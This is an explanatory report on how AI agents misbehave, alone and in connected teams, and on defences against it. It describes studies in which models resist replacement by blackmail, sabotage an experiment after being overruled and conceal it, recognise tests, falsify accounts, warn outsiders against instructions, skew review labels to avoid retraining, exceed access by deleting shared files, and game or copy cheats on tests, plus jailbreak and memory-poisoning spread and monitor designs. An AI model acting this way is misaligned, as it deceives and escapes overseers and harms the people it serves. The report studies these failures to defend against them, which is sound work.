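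The agent already had access to read the company's mail and send replies as part of its job, so a blackmail message would have passed every permission check.

Anthropic tested 16 models from across the industry. According to *Literature Review*, a summary of the study, the models engaged in blackmail and corporate espionage, and in some cases let a person die by doing nothing. They did this without prompting from an attacker, when they were threatened with replacement or their goal conflicted with the company's. Claude Opus 4's highest blackmail rate was 96%, a figure Anthropic repeated in *Teaching Claude why*, a 2026 post on its later training work. Directly ordering the models not to behave this way helped, but they often disobeyed.

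Apolo, an AI vendor, argues on its blog that a tendency to survive by any means is a symptom of something wrong in the training, even if the scenario that brought it out was contrived. It concedes that engineers don't usually copy the company's AI into emails about their extramarital affairs.

Later work at Anthropic partly supports the critics. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think the model took the prompt for the start of a dramatic story and acted the way AI characters in such stories usually do. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The 96% rate is therefore weak evidence of how often an agent that pays invoices would blackmail anyone. But the researchers also found a more ordinary cause, which is that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which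 the model had no tools. That gap could affect an agent in any setting.

Real agents have done something similar. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent that offered code to matplotlib, a public software library. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision.

### What newer models did

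Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the blackmail test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released slightly earlier, had a blackmail rate near zero, but its good results were misleading. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the research group FAR.AI's website, attributes its clean record on Anthropic's misalignment tests to the model recognising when it was being tested. Kutasov and colleagues add that Anthropic had trained it on invented scenarios very similar to the blackmail test. In situations very different from those, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the next large model.

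Lynch and colleagues therefore looked for failures in new scenarios, using models from six developers. They ran each scenario 20 times per model and had GPT-5.5 classify the results. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment on ethical grounds, and its managers overrule it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. In one of those 11 runs, it reported success and admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked whether the approved version had really run. Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorised change in one run. The other ten models hid nothing in 200 runs, though each interfered openly in 2 to 13 of its 20 runs.

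In another scenario, closer to the procurement agent's work, a founder who is closing his company asks the agent on his laptop to tidy up the accounts, which show a $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 falsified the records in all 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in 13. Claude Opus 4.8 did so once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. An agent that falsifies the records is obeying its principal, so it isn't rogue even in the broad sense, but the investors still lose out. In a different run, GPT-5.5 warned the investors from the founder's laptop after he had told it to stop. Lynch and colleagues think it should have refused to help and done nothing further. Sound aims are evidently hard to specify, because the developer has to teach the model when to obey, when to refuse and when to leave a decision to somebody else.

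These figures are a poor basis for ranking models. The researchers searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios against a few models, so a low score may mean only that they hadn't found a version in which that model fails. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs that the situation might be a test.

The study also tested language models as reviewers, which matters to people who would rather rely on monitors, since many monitors are language models too. Lynch and colleagues gave AI reviewers transcripts in which a model had refused, on ethical grounds, to do what its operator asked. The reviewers had to label each transcript as compliant or non-compliant, and the correct label was always non-compliant. When the prompt stated that Anthropic would use the non-compliant label to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of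 calls. The error rate was 16.7% when the prompt stated that the compliant label would have this effect.

A stricter definition of compliance cut errors under the original prompt to 6.7%, mostly because the reviewer stopped giving usable labels. The transcripts were about mass surveillance and distress in AI systems, which Claude models often treat as morally important, so the effect may be much smaller for transcripts about invoices. Still, a company that uses a model to monitor its agents depends on how that model was trained.

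### What training changes

Kutasov and colleagues compared several ways of training a model out of this behaviour. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in three kinds of staged scenario: blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime. The model did harm in 22% of runs on average. They then gave copies of the model different extra training and measured the amount in tokens.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Harmful runs |
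|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI does no harm | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of the right action made little difference until the responses also gave good reasons for it. The result for advice, in the last row, is more surprising because the training examples look nothing like the test. In each one, a person could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the model talks through what they should do. The model has no tools and faces no dilemma itself. This training still worked as well as 28 times as much text about AI systems in trap scenarios, and it gave the best overall result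 on a separate, broader audit of misbehaviour.

The quality of the advice mattered a lot. In the full procedure, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers skipped this step, the model did harm in 19% of runs, almost as often as with no extra training.

In other experiments, they trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI characters who behave well. The best mixture lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though few of the stories were related to blackmail. The improvement also persisted through later reinforcement learning. This suggests that a developer of the procurement agent would do better to teach the model why companies check deliveries than to show it thousands of rejected invoices.

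### How far good behaviour carries over

Seven months later, their Anthropic colleague Lindsey (2026) was less optimistic, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on scenarios like the test improved the test score without improving the model's results on separate audits. They consider this risky because the developer loses a way to detect the fault while most of it remains. They claim that broader training carries over better, which they tested mainly on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. They don't expect this training to stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training reward cheating.

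*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some evidence for optimism. In the study, AI agents devised training methods for ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't trained against, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But all ten faults already had public benchmarks, so the agents could measure their progress. A company's own judgment about which payments its agent should have questioned is much harder to turn into a score.

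Bad behaviour can also carry over from training. Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 of its real training environments in which a model could score well by cheating. In later simulations, this model tried to break out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own scoring. The same model without the extra training did nothing as severe.

Flaws of this kind are common enough to matter. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in spring 2026, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems ranging from cheatable scoring to broken tasks. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic suspects that such flaws contributed to its security incidents that summer. Developers who want to fix an agent's aims in training therefore need to monitor the training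 well.

### How much models differ

A company that buys a model can't retrain it in these ways, but it can choose which one to buy. In December 2026, the security firm Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary.

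In one clear example of an agent misusing the access it was given, someone asked it to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
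| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The seven lowest rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The gap between the highest and lowest rates among Google's models is nearly as wide as the gap across all the models, so a buyer should check the particular model rather than rely on the developer's name.

Each score is an average over the 25 scenarios, so it doesn't show how the cheating is distributed. A model that scores 8% might cheat in about one run in twelve in every scenario, or it might cheat every time in two scenarios and never in the other 23. The second pattern would be easier to manage if the company knew which tasks not to give the model.

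It is also not always clear what counts as cheating. Human inspectors and AI judges usually decide, but Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that both can be unreliable and instead builds tasks with known loopholes so that software can record when an agent uses one. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in a UK AISI test cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. Agents may also cheat more in groups. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, found that agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

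### Reading a model's internal activity

One reason to look inside a model is that its behaviour in tests is weaker evidence if it can tell that it is being tested. Another, according to Lindsey, is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor that reads the reasoning has less to read. Anthropic has developed a method that turns a model's internal numbers into readable text and, according to The Jerusalem Post, has used it in pre-release audits.

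AcMAS, a system from July 2026, is simpler and comes with detailed test results. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, designed it to find compromised agents in a group. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers known as activations. AcMAS uses those from the last layer, at the last token of each response, because by then they reflect everything the model has read and written. It works in four steps:

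1. The operator collects responses from runs known to be normal. About 50 runs are enough.
2. Software scales each list of activations to the same length and averages them. The average is the prototype, a picture of normal activity.
3. For each new response, the software measures how far the activations point away from the prototype.
4. If the difference exceeds a threshold, it flags the agent.

In symbols, the prototype $\mu$ and the divergence $\delta$ are

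$$\mu = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} \frac{h_k}{\lVert h_k \rVert} \qquad\qquad \delta = 1 - \cos(h, \mu)$$

where $h_1, \dots, h_M$ are the activations from normal responses and $h$ is the activation from the new one. A divergence of 0 means that the new activity points in exactly the same direction as the prototype. Xu and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.12 worked best. At 0.08 the false alarm rate rose to 12%, and at 0.16 the system missed 15% of compromised agents.

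The tests of AcMAS covered five settings. Two used misinformation disguised as an ordinary query, one with common-sense questions (CSQA) and one with school mathematics (GSM8K). In the third, compromised agents passed on misleading results from tools (InjecAgent). In the last two, the attacker planted false entries in some agents' memories (PoisonRAG and HotPotQA). The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. The first figure in each cell is for agents that take turns in fixed rounds, and the second is for agents that each work at their own pace.

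| Setting | AcMAS | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.74 / 0.46 | 0.58 / 0.35 |
| GSM8K | 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.71 / 0.44 | 0.56 / 0.33 |
| InjecAgent | 0.93 / 0.92 | 0.69 / 0.41 | 0.54 / 0.31 |
| PoisonRAG | 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.72 / 0.43 | 0.57 / 0.33 |
| HotPotQA | 0.94 / 0.93 | 0.70 / 0.42 | 0.55 / 0.32 |

G-Safeguard and BlindGuard analyse agents' messages and who sends them to whom. They do much worse when agents don't communicate in fixed rounds, because messages then arrive late and out of order. AcMAS examines each agent separately, so message order hardly affects it. Its false alarm rate stayed between 4% and 7%, and each check took about three milliseconds on a data-centre chip.

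AcMAS can also respond to an alarm by pushing the agent's activations back towards the prototype and having it answer again. On HotPotQA, the group then produced an answer, right or wrong, for 98% of its tasks, compared with 68% when the system cut off the flagged agents instead.

The main practical obstacle is that only whoever runs the model can read its activations. A company that uses a commercial model over the internet receives only text. Xu and colleagues tested AcMAS on openly available models, including DeepSeek-V3 and a small Llama model, and each model needed its own prototype. They point out that many companies already keep sensitive work on such models. But closed models had the lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's test, so a company may have to choose between a model that rarely cheats and one it can inspect.

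### Faulty aims and outside attackers

All five AcMAS settings involve an attack on an otherwise sound model, and the method is less suited to a model whose own aims are at fault. If the procurement agent has always been inclined to skip delivery checks, the prototype built from its "normal" runs will include that inclination. A backdoor might be easier to find, since its trigger could push the model away from its usual activity, but Xu and colleagues didn't test one. To find a fault that has always been there, an inspector needs to know what the activity means, not just whether it is unusual. Anthropic's method of converting activity into text is meant to show this.

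Training is most useful against faulty aims, because it is the only one of the four approaches that can remove them. It may also help with badly specified tasks. For example, a company might order its agent to eliminate late payments, which is a reasonable goal that the agent could reach by ignoring a rule. The dilemmas in the advice that Kutasov and colleagues used are similar. An agent trained well in this way might ask whether the company really wants it to approve invoices without checking them.

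Training lowers the chance that each attack succeeds, but attackers can keep trying. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, the success rate per attempt was 0.3% against the most resistant of 24 models and 11.4% against the least resistant. By contrast, repeated attempts don't weaken a payments system that refuses unknown accounts.

Good aims also can't make up for missing information. Even an honest agent with the best possible training may pay the criminal's £40,000 invoice if it can't tell who sent it. Inspecting the model won't identify the sender either, because the model's activations depend on the text it receives, which is the same whoever sent it.

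## The case for treating connected agents as one system

Access limits, training and most monitors apply to agents one at a time. A company can give each agent a narrow account, watch its log and choose a well-behaved model, and still pay the wrong firm because each agent relied on what another had told it. This is a cascading failure, in which a fault in one agent or tool causes faults in others that depend on it. People who want to treat connected agents as one system argue that inspecting each agent separately can miss such failures, so the connections need their own safeguards.

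In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers asked three copies of the same model to move one program to a new programming language, but named a different language to each copy and told none of them about the others. Each request was reasonable. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that somebody was deliberately obstructing them and began to shut down each other's work and lock each other's accounts. Claude Mythos 5 ended 98% of its 120 runs in a truce, while most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Testing any one of these agents alone would not have revealed the conflict, because the agent would have just followed its instructions.

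### How one false record becomes a payment

Suppose the company now runs four agents. The procurement agent receives invoices and assigns tasks to the other three. A records agent looks up suppliers, a vetting agent decides whether the company may pay them, and a payments agent sends the money. A faulty import copies another firm's account number into Acme's entry in the supplier file. Acme then sends a genuine invoice for £9,000.

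1. The procurement agent asks the records agent for Acme's details.
2. The records agent calls the supplier-file tool, which returns the wrong account number. The result also shows that an automatic import changed the number last night and that nobody has confirmed it.
3. The records agent writes a short summary with Acme's name, status and account number. It leaves out the note about the import.
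4. The vetting agent finds Acme on the list of approved suppliers and marks the summary "verified".
5. The procurement agent forwards the summary with the invoice, and the payments agent pays £9,000 to the wrong firm.

| Agent | What it could have checked | What it passed on about the number's origin |
|---|---|---|
| Records agent | Whether Acme's last payment went to the same account | Nothing |
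| Vetting agent | The full entry in the supplier file, including the note about the import | A false assurance that somebody had checked the number |
| Procurement agent | Whether "verified" covered the account number or only the supplier | The same false assurance |
| Payments agent | The name on the receiving account | Nothing, because the money had gone |

Step 3 dropped the record of where the account number came from, and step 4 replaced it with a false one. No agent exceeded its access or disobeyed an instruction. A monitor reading the payments agent's log would find a verified supplier and a genuine invoice. Even a payments system that accepts account numbers only from the supplier file would let this payment through, because the wrong number is in the file.

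Tests on real agent software show the same pattern. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in the instructions of the first agent in a team. They counted another agent as adopting the error if it repeated the notice or reached a conclusion that depended on it. In five of the six popular agent-team frameworks they tested, every agent had adopted the error by the end. Some of those teams included a reviewer or a quality checker, which did not reliably stop it. Delay also made the error harder to undo. When the researchers stepped in at the second message, the team had produced an average of one round of contaminated work, and by the sixth message it had produced 3.9 rounds.

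### Other ways for a fault to travel

Agents pass more than false information to each other, and a safeguard against false information may not work against the rest.

Instructions can spread from agent to agent. Researchers first showed this in 2024, when a project called Agent Smith spread a jailbreak, an input that makes a model ignore its safety training, through agents that met in random pairs. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mind Viruses* that in much of that early work the software did the copying, because a shared memory stored incoming material word for word. They tested whether agents would adopt an idea and choose to pass it on. They used a language model to refine candidate messages over many generations, keeping those that spread best. They tried these messages on a team of six coding agents and on chains of agents that met briefly in pairs.

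Some harmless ideas spread, such as a passion for whales, and so did some harmful ones, such as AI supremacy, though less well. Susceptibility depended heavily on the model. In the chains, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted completely, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers also searched Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several attempts to spread ideas but no evidence that they had much success. They call the risk real but currently limited.

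Borrowed authority is the confused deputy problem extended across a longer chain of agents. Narrowing credentials at each handover keeps one agent from inheriting another's powers, but it doesn't affect informal authority like that in the supplier example, where the payments agent paid because another agent had written "verified".

Shared memory lets a fault outlast the agent that introduced it. One agent can save a wrong account number, and another can read it a month later, after the company has corrected the supplier file. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) notes that shared memory makes damage much harder to undo. Where an agent saves something also matters. In the chain tests by Papadopoulos and colleagues, some agents saved the self-copying message in a file that the software loaded into their instructions at the start of every session. Those agents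 infected the next agent in 55% of meetings. The rate was lower, at 17%, for agents that saved the message in an ordinary file, mostly because they never mentioned it.

Agents can flood a shared service with retries even when none of them has a false belief or a bad instruction. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that asked again 30 times a second. In one run, the queue received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. Asking again is a sensible response to a busy system for a single agent, but if the bank's payment service slowed down, a few dozen agents retrying this way could keep it from recovering.

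### Cheating that agents learn from each other

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from their peers, as Vaid found in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The experiments were preregistered, so Vaid fixed the design and main analysis before collecting the data. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade getting round the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task. Making the faulty test pass therefore counted as cheating, while an honest agent could fail the test or report it.

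Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. A later experiment traced the higher rate to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Thirty of 68 agents that worked alone with this sentence cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that didn't get it.

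Once the team's record contained a cheat marked "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, against 4% of those whose record held only honest work. Further experiments changed one thing at a time:

| What changed | Agents cheating before the change | After |
|---|---|---|
| One accepted cheat added to the record, GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| The same, GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| The same, GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |
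| A line added to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| A warning from an honest agent, with the cheat unlabelled | 64% | 21% |

Rejecting one agent's cheat did not reliably stop others from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the code stayed in the record for other agents to read, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it cheated too. When the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated even after an honest agent's warning, compared with 20% after the same warning about an unlabelled cheat.

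Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Each network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the planted honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%.

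These are large effects in a well-controlled study, but the setting favours cheating. Every task was a programming problem that an honest agent couldn't pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Behaviour also varied greatly with the task, and it varied with the model. None of 3,055 agents cheated on the networks' second problem, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat.

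*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) ranks the developers in the opposite order. The team trained small open models until they learned to fake passing results, then showed their code to other models as a teammate's work. Claude Opus 4.7 copied the trick in up to 85% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in less than 1%. But when GPT-5.5 was given further attempts after failing, it used the trick in up to 29.5% of cases. A company that tests only an agent's first attempt could therefore badly underestimate how easily the agent copies cheating from other agents.

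The cheating also affected agents that didn't copy it. When coordinating agents assigned tasks to coders, several models gave more work to the cheat than to an honest version of the same coder, apparently because of its excellent test results. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that bad behaviour may also have spread between agents outside the laboratory, in one of the incidents of 2026, though it is unclear how strongly.

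### A simple model of spread

A short calculation gives a first idea of when a fault will spread. Suppose each agent feeds its output to $k$ others, and each of those adopts a fault with probability $p$. One faulty agent then produces $kp$ more on average, and the expected number of newly faulty agents after $n$ handoffs is

$$N_n = (kp)^n$$

This number tends to grow if $kp$ is above 1 and to shrink if it is below 1. With $k=4$ and $p=0.4$, $kp$ is 1.6. If checks at the handoffs stop half the transmissions, $p$ falls to 0.2 and $kp$ to 0.8.

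| Handoffs | New faulty agents without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 0.3 |

With the checks, the fault reaches four more agents on average before it dies out, whereas without them it spreads until no agents are left to reach. The main attraction of placing safeguards at the connections is that they don't have to be perfect. Papadopoulos and colleagues use the same threshold, and their figure of 55% per meeting implies that a message could keep spreading if each infected agent met just two new ones.

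Real systems break the calculation's assumptions that every agent feeds the same number of others, that none of those others has the fault yet, and that each adopts it independently with the same probability.

An error can still get through a short chain when the average is below 1. In the supplier example, each agent passes the account number to only one other, so $kp$ can't exceed 1. If each of the three handoffs after the summary lets the error through 90% of the time, the wrong payment goes out 73% of the time. A fault can also die out on its own when the average is above 1. At 1.6, this happens in about 23% of cases, most often because none of the first four agents adopts it.

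Agents may also repeat an error round after round, or drop it later. Xie and colleagues allow for both. They write $s_i(t)$ for the probability that agent $i$ holds the error in round $t$, and update it as follows:

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_{j}\bigl(1-\beta\,a_{ij}\,s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $\beta$ is the chance that one message passes the error on, $\delta$ is the chance that an agent drops it in a given round, and $a_{ij}$ is 1 if agent $i$ reads agent $j$'s output and 0 otherwise. The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one message gets through. While the error is still rare, it grows if

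$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta$$

where $A$ is the table of all the connections and $\rho(A)$, its spectral radius, measures how strongly they can amplify something that circulates. If every agent reads exactly $k$ others, $\rho(A)$ equals $k$. The condition then has the same meaning as the simple one, because an agent that keeps the error for $1/\delta$ rounds on average passes it on about $k\beta/\delta$ times.

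When Xie and colleagues fitted this model to their tests, $\delta$ was never above 0.025, so agents almost never dropped the error unaided. The formula has the same weakness with short chains, because $\rho(A)$ is zero in a strictly one-way chain, yet an error can still travel to the end. The researchers describe the condition as a rule of thumb, not a calibrated prediction.

Honest work can dilute a fault. In the coding chains studied by Hu and colleagues, each agent read $k$ solutions that had passed the tests for the previous agent. They prove that, while cheats are rare, their share among passing solutions changes at each step by a factor of

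$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}$$

where $\theta_1$ is the chance that an agent cheats after seeing exactly one cheat among the $k$ solutions, and $u_0$ is its success rate when it has seen none. Suppose an agent reads five solutions and has a 10% chance of copying a single cheat. If it normally solves 80% of its tasks, the factor is 0.6 and the cheating fades. If the tasks are so hard that it solves only 30%, the factor is 1.7 and the cheating grows. The same team of agents can therefore be safe on easy work and unsafe on hard work.

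The chance of adoption can also change along the chain. In one chain on hard tasks, agents gave more and better justifications for the cheat as they rewrote it, and its share grew. In *Mind Viruses*, by contrast, ideas often lost their original content as each agent reworded them. A company that measured $p$ only at the first handoff could therefore be wrong about its value at the fifth.

### How the layout of connections changes the damage

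The simple model treats all agents alike, but a faulty agent's position can matter more than the fault itself. Xie and colleagues compared errors that began with the central agent in a star-shaped team with errors that began with one of the workers around it.

| Framework | Error starts at the centre | Error starts with a worker |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 100% infected | 9.7% |
| CrewAI | 100% infected | 15.9% |

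The company should therefore focus most of its checks on agents that many others depend on. In the supplier example, the procurement agent is the hub, but the records agent may be just as influential if every payment relies on its summaries.

Findings differ on which layout is safest. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), where some agents deliberately did poor work, teams with a supervisor lost 5.5 points of accuracy, flat teams 10.5 and one-way chains 23.7. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) instead tested faults in the messages, such as messages that never arrived, and found that flat teams did better than supervised teams or chains.

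The two results are compatible if the best layout depends on the fault. When several agents do the same job and one gets it wrong, a supervisor can catch the error by comparing their answers. An extra route helps if a message goes missing, because the evidence can arrive another way. But in *When Messages Go Wrong*, the benefit of the extra route fell below 0.7% when the fault occurred before the routes divided. The supplier error also occurs before that point, so sending the same false record through two vetting agents would produce two matching approvals.

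The extra route also did little to prevent failures that nobody notices. Runs failed silently 17.6% of the time in chains and 16.6% of the time in flat teams, so the flat layout mainly prevented failures that someone would have seen anyway. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) also points out that changing the layout usually changes the number of messages, so a team may look safer only because its agents exchange fewer messages.

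### Safeguards at the handoffs

The supplier error could have been stopped by a system that kept a record of where each claim came from. Xie and colleagues built one that sits between agents and works on their messages:

1. Software splits each message into single claims, such as "Acme's account number ends in 4417".
2. It compares each claim with those it has already confirmed, and keeps a record of who made the claim and what it rests on.
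3. If the claim follows from confirmed ones, it passes. If it contradicts them, the software returns the message to its author with the conflicting evidence.
4. If the software can't tell, the claim counts as uncertain, and the company's settings determine what happens next.

The Speed setting labels uncertain claims and lets them through. Balanced verifies those from influential agents, and Strict verifies every uncertain claim. The researchers compared these settings with three other defences on teams that had received a planted falsehood. The table gives averages, and its last column shows the cost of each usable, error-free result.

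| Defence | Results free of the error | Free of the error and usable | Tokens per good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| A guard that checks whole messages (AGrail) | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| A guard that checks which agent acts next | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |
| Claim tracking, Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Claim tracking, Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
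| Claim tracking, Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

The two guards kept the error out of many results mainly by stopping the work. Claim tracking removed the bad claim and let the rest of the message through. The cheapest setting gave most of the benefit, and Strict cost nearly three times as much for five more points. Performance was less consistent on LangGraph, where the Speed setting protected only 58% of runs against one kind of planted claim.

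Detection helped little without blocking. When the researchers left the detector on but switched off blocking, only 3.1% of runs ended free of the error, against 2.2% with no defence. The agents also used more tokens than in any other variant of that test.

The Speed setting would have labeled Acme's account number as unconfirmed, a detail that the records agent's summary lost. The Strict setting would have tried to verify the number, but the result would depend on the reference it checked against. Xie and colleagues used a reference collection they had built themselves. If the company used its supplier file as the reference, the software would confirm the wrong number.

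INFA-Guard looks for faulty agents instead of faulty claims. In *INFA-GUARD* (January 2026), Zhou, Lu and colleagues noticed that earlier defences looked for the attacker's agent but ignored the honest agents it had persuaded, which keep spreading the error after the attacker has gone. INFA-Guard tracks how each agent's messages change from round to round, and a small neural network uses these changes and the team's layout to estimate whether each agent is sound, infected or an attacker. The system also takes into account that an infected agent should have a faulty neighbour. It then replaces attackers with copies of a sound agent and uses a language model to clean up the replies of infected ones.

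The table gives the share of agents with wrong or harmful answers after three rounds, in teams running GPT-4o mini. G-Safeguard is the earlier system that AcMAS also outperformed.

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading prompts, common-sense questions | 59.3% | 31.7% | 23.3% |
| Misleading prompts, general knowledge | 41.0% | 17.5% | 15.0% |
| Misleading prompts, school mathematics | 18.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
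| Misuse of tools | 67.5% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| False entries in memory | 38.3% | 18.0% | 6.1% |

It also lowered the share from 17.3% to 9.2% in teams of 50 agents without retraining, and it increased token use by less than 10%. However, it needs at least one round of conversation before it can act, and an agent may send a payment in that round. It also needs labelled examples of attacks for training. Because it treats an infected agent with no faulty neighbour as a likely false alarm, it may do worse when several agents independently read the same bad record.

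Isolating groups of agents from each other limits how far a fault can spread. In *Mind Viruses*, when the agent carrying the idea could reach only one member of the coding team, who had to pass it on to the others, few of them adopted it. Starting a new agent also helps isolate a fault. In Vaid's study, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a new agent took over with only the old agent's notes, the figure was 39%, close to the 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. A company could therefore give each invoice to a new agent, though that agent would lack any useful experience the old one had gained.

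A circuit breaker stops traffic after repeated failures. It is the natural safeguard against floods of retries because it doesn't depend on the agents' judgement. Xie and colleagues included one in their system that drops a rejected claim once an agent has rewritten it a set number of times, but they did not measure its effect separately.

Limits on delegation depth cap how many times agents may hand on a task. If each agent can delegate to four others, a fault in the first agent can reach at most 20 more under a limit of two handovers, and 84 under a limit of three. The experimental evidence is indirect. The extra step weakened the spread of ideas in the coding team, but when Papadopoulos and colleagues refined their messages for long chains, infection rates stayed roughly constant from one handover to the next. A depth limit is therefore best seen as a cap on the damage, like a spending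 cap.

The easiest measure to apply in any of these studies was a one-paragraph warning in an agent's instructions about self-spreading ideas. In the chain tests, it stopped nearly all infections and remained effective when the researchers refined their messages against it. Some warned agents even persuaded infected ones to remove the message. But a warning has to describe the danger in advance. Vaid suggests changing the system itself so that it marks work as accepted only after the work has passed tests that the agents can't see.

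### When the checkers share a blind spot

Many of these safeguards have one agent check another, and critics object that both may make the same mistake. Copies of a model behave far more alike than people do. When Anthropic started 30 agents on building a game, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. If the vetting agent and the records agent use the same model, both may treat the same details as unimportant.

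Suppose that in the spread model each agent feeds eight others and $p$ is 0.4, so $kp$ is 3.2. A check that stops half of the transmissions lowers this to 1.6, and a second, independent check lowers it to 0.8, so the fault dies out. If the second check always misses what the first one missed, $kp$ stays at 1.6 and the company has paid for a second check that doesn't reduce the spread.

However, two copies of a model don't necessarily share a blind spot if they have different roles. GPT-5.6 Luna agents readily copied accepted cheats, but when the same model's only job was to review code, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats in Vaid's experiment.

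Shared information seems to be the greater danger. Hu and colleagues asked separate verifier agents to accept or reject code, and the verifiers blocked most of the cheats. When they also saw that the code had passed the flawed tests, most let more cheats through. The strictest verifiers also rejected some honest solutions. Similarly, the vetting agent in the supplier example would probably do better if it had to look up Acme itself, without seeing the records agent's summary.

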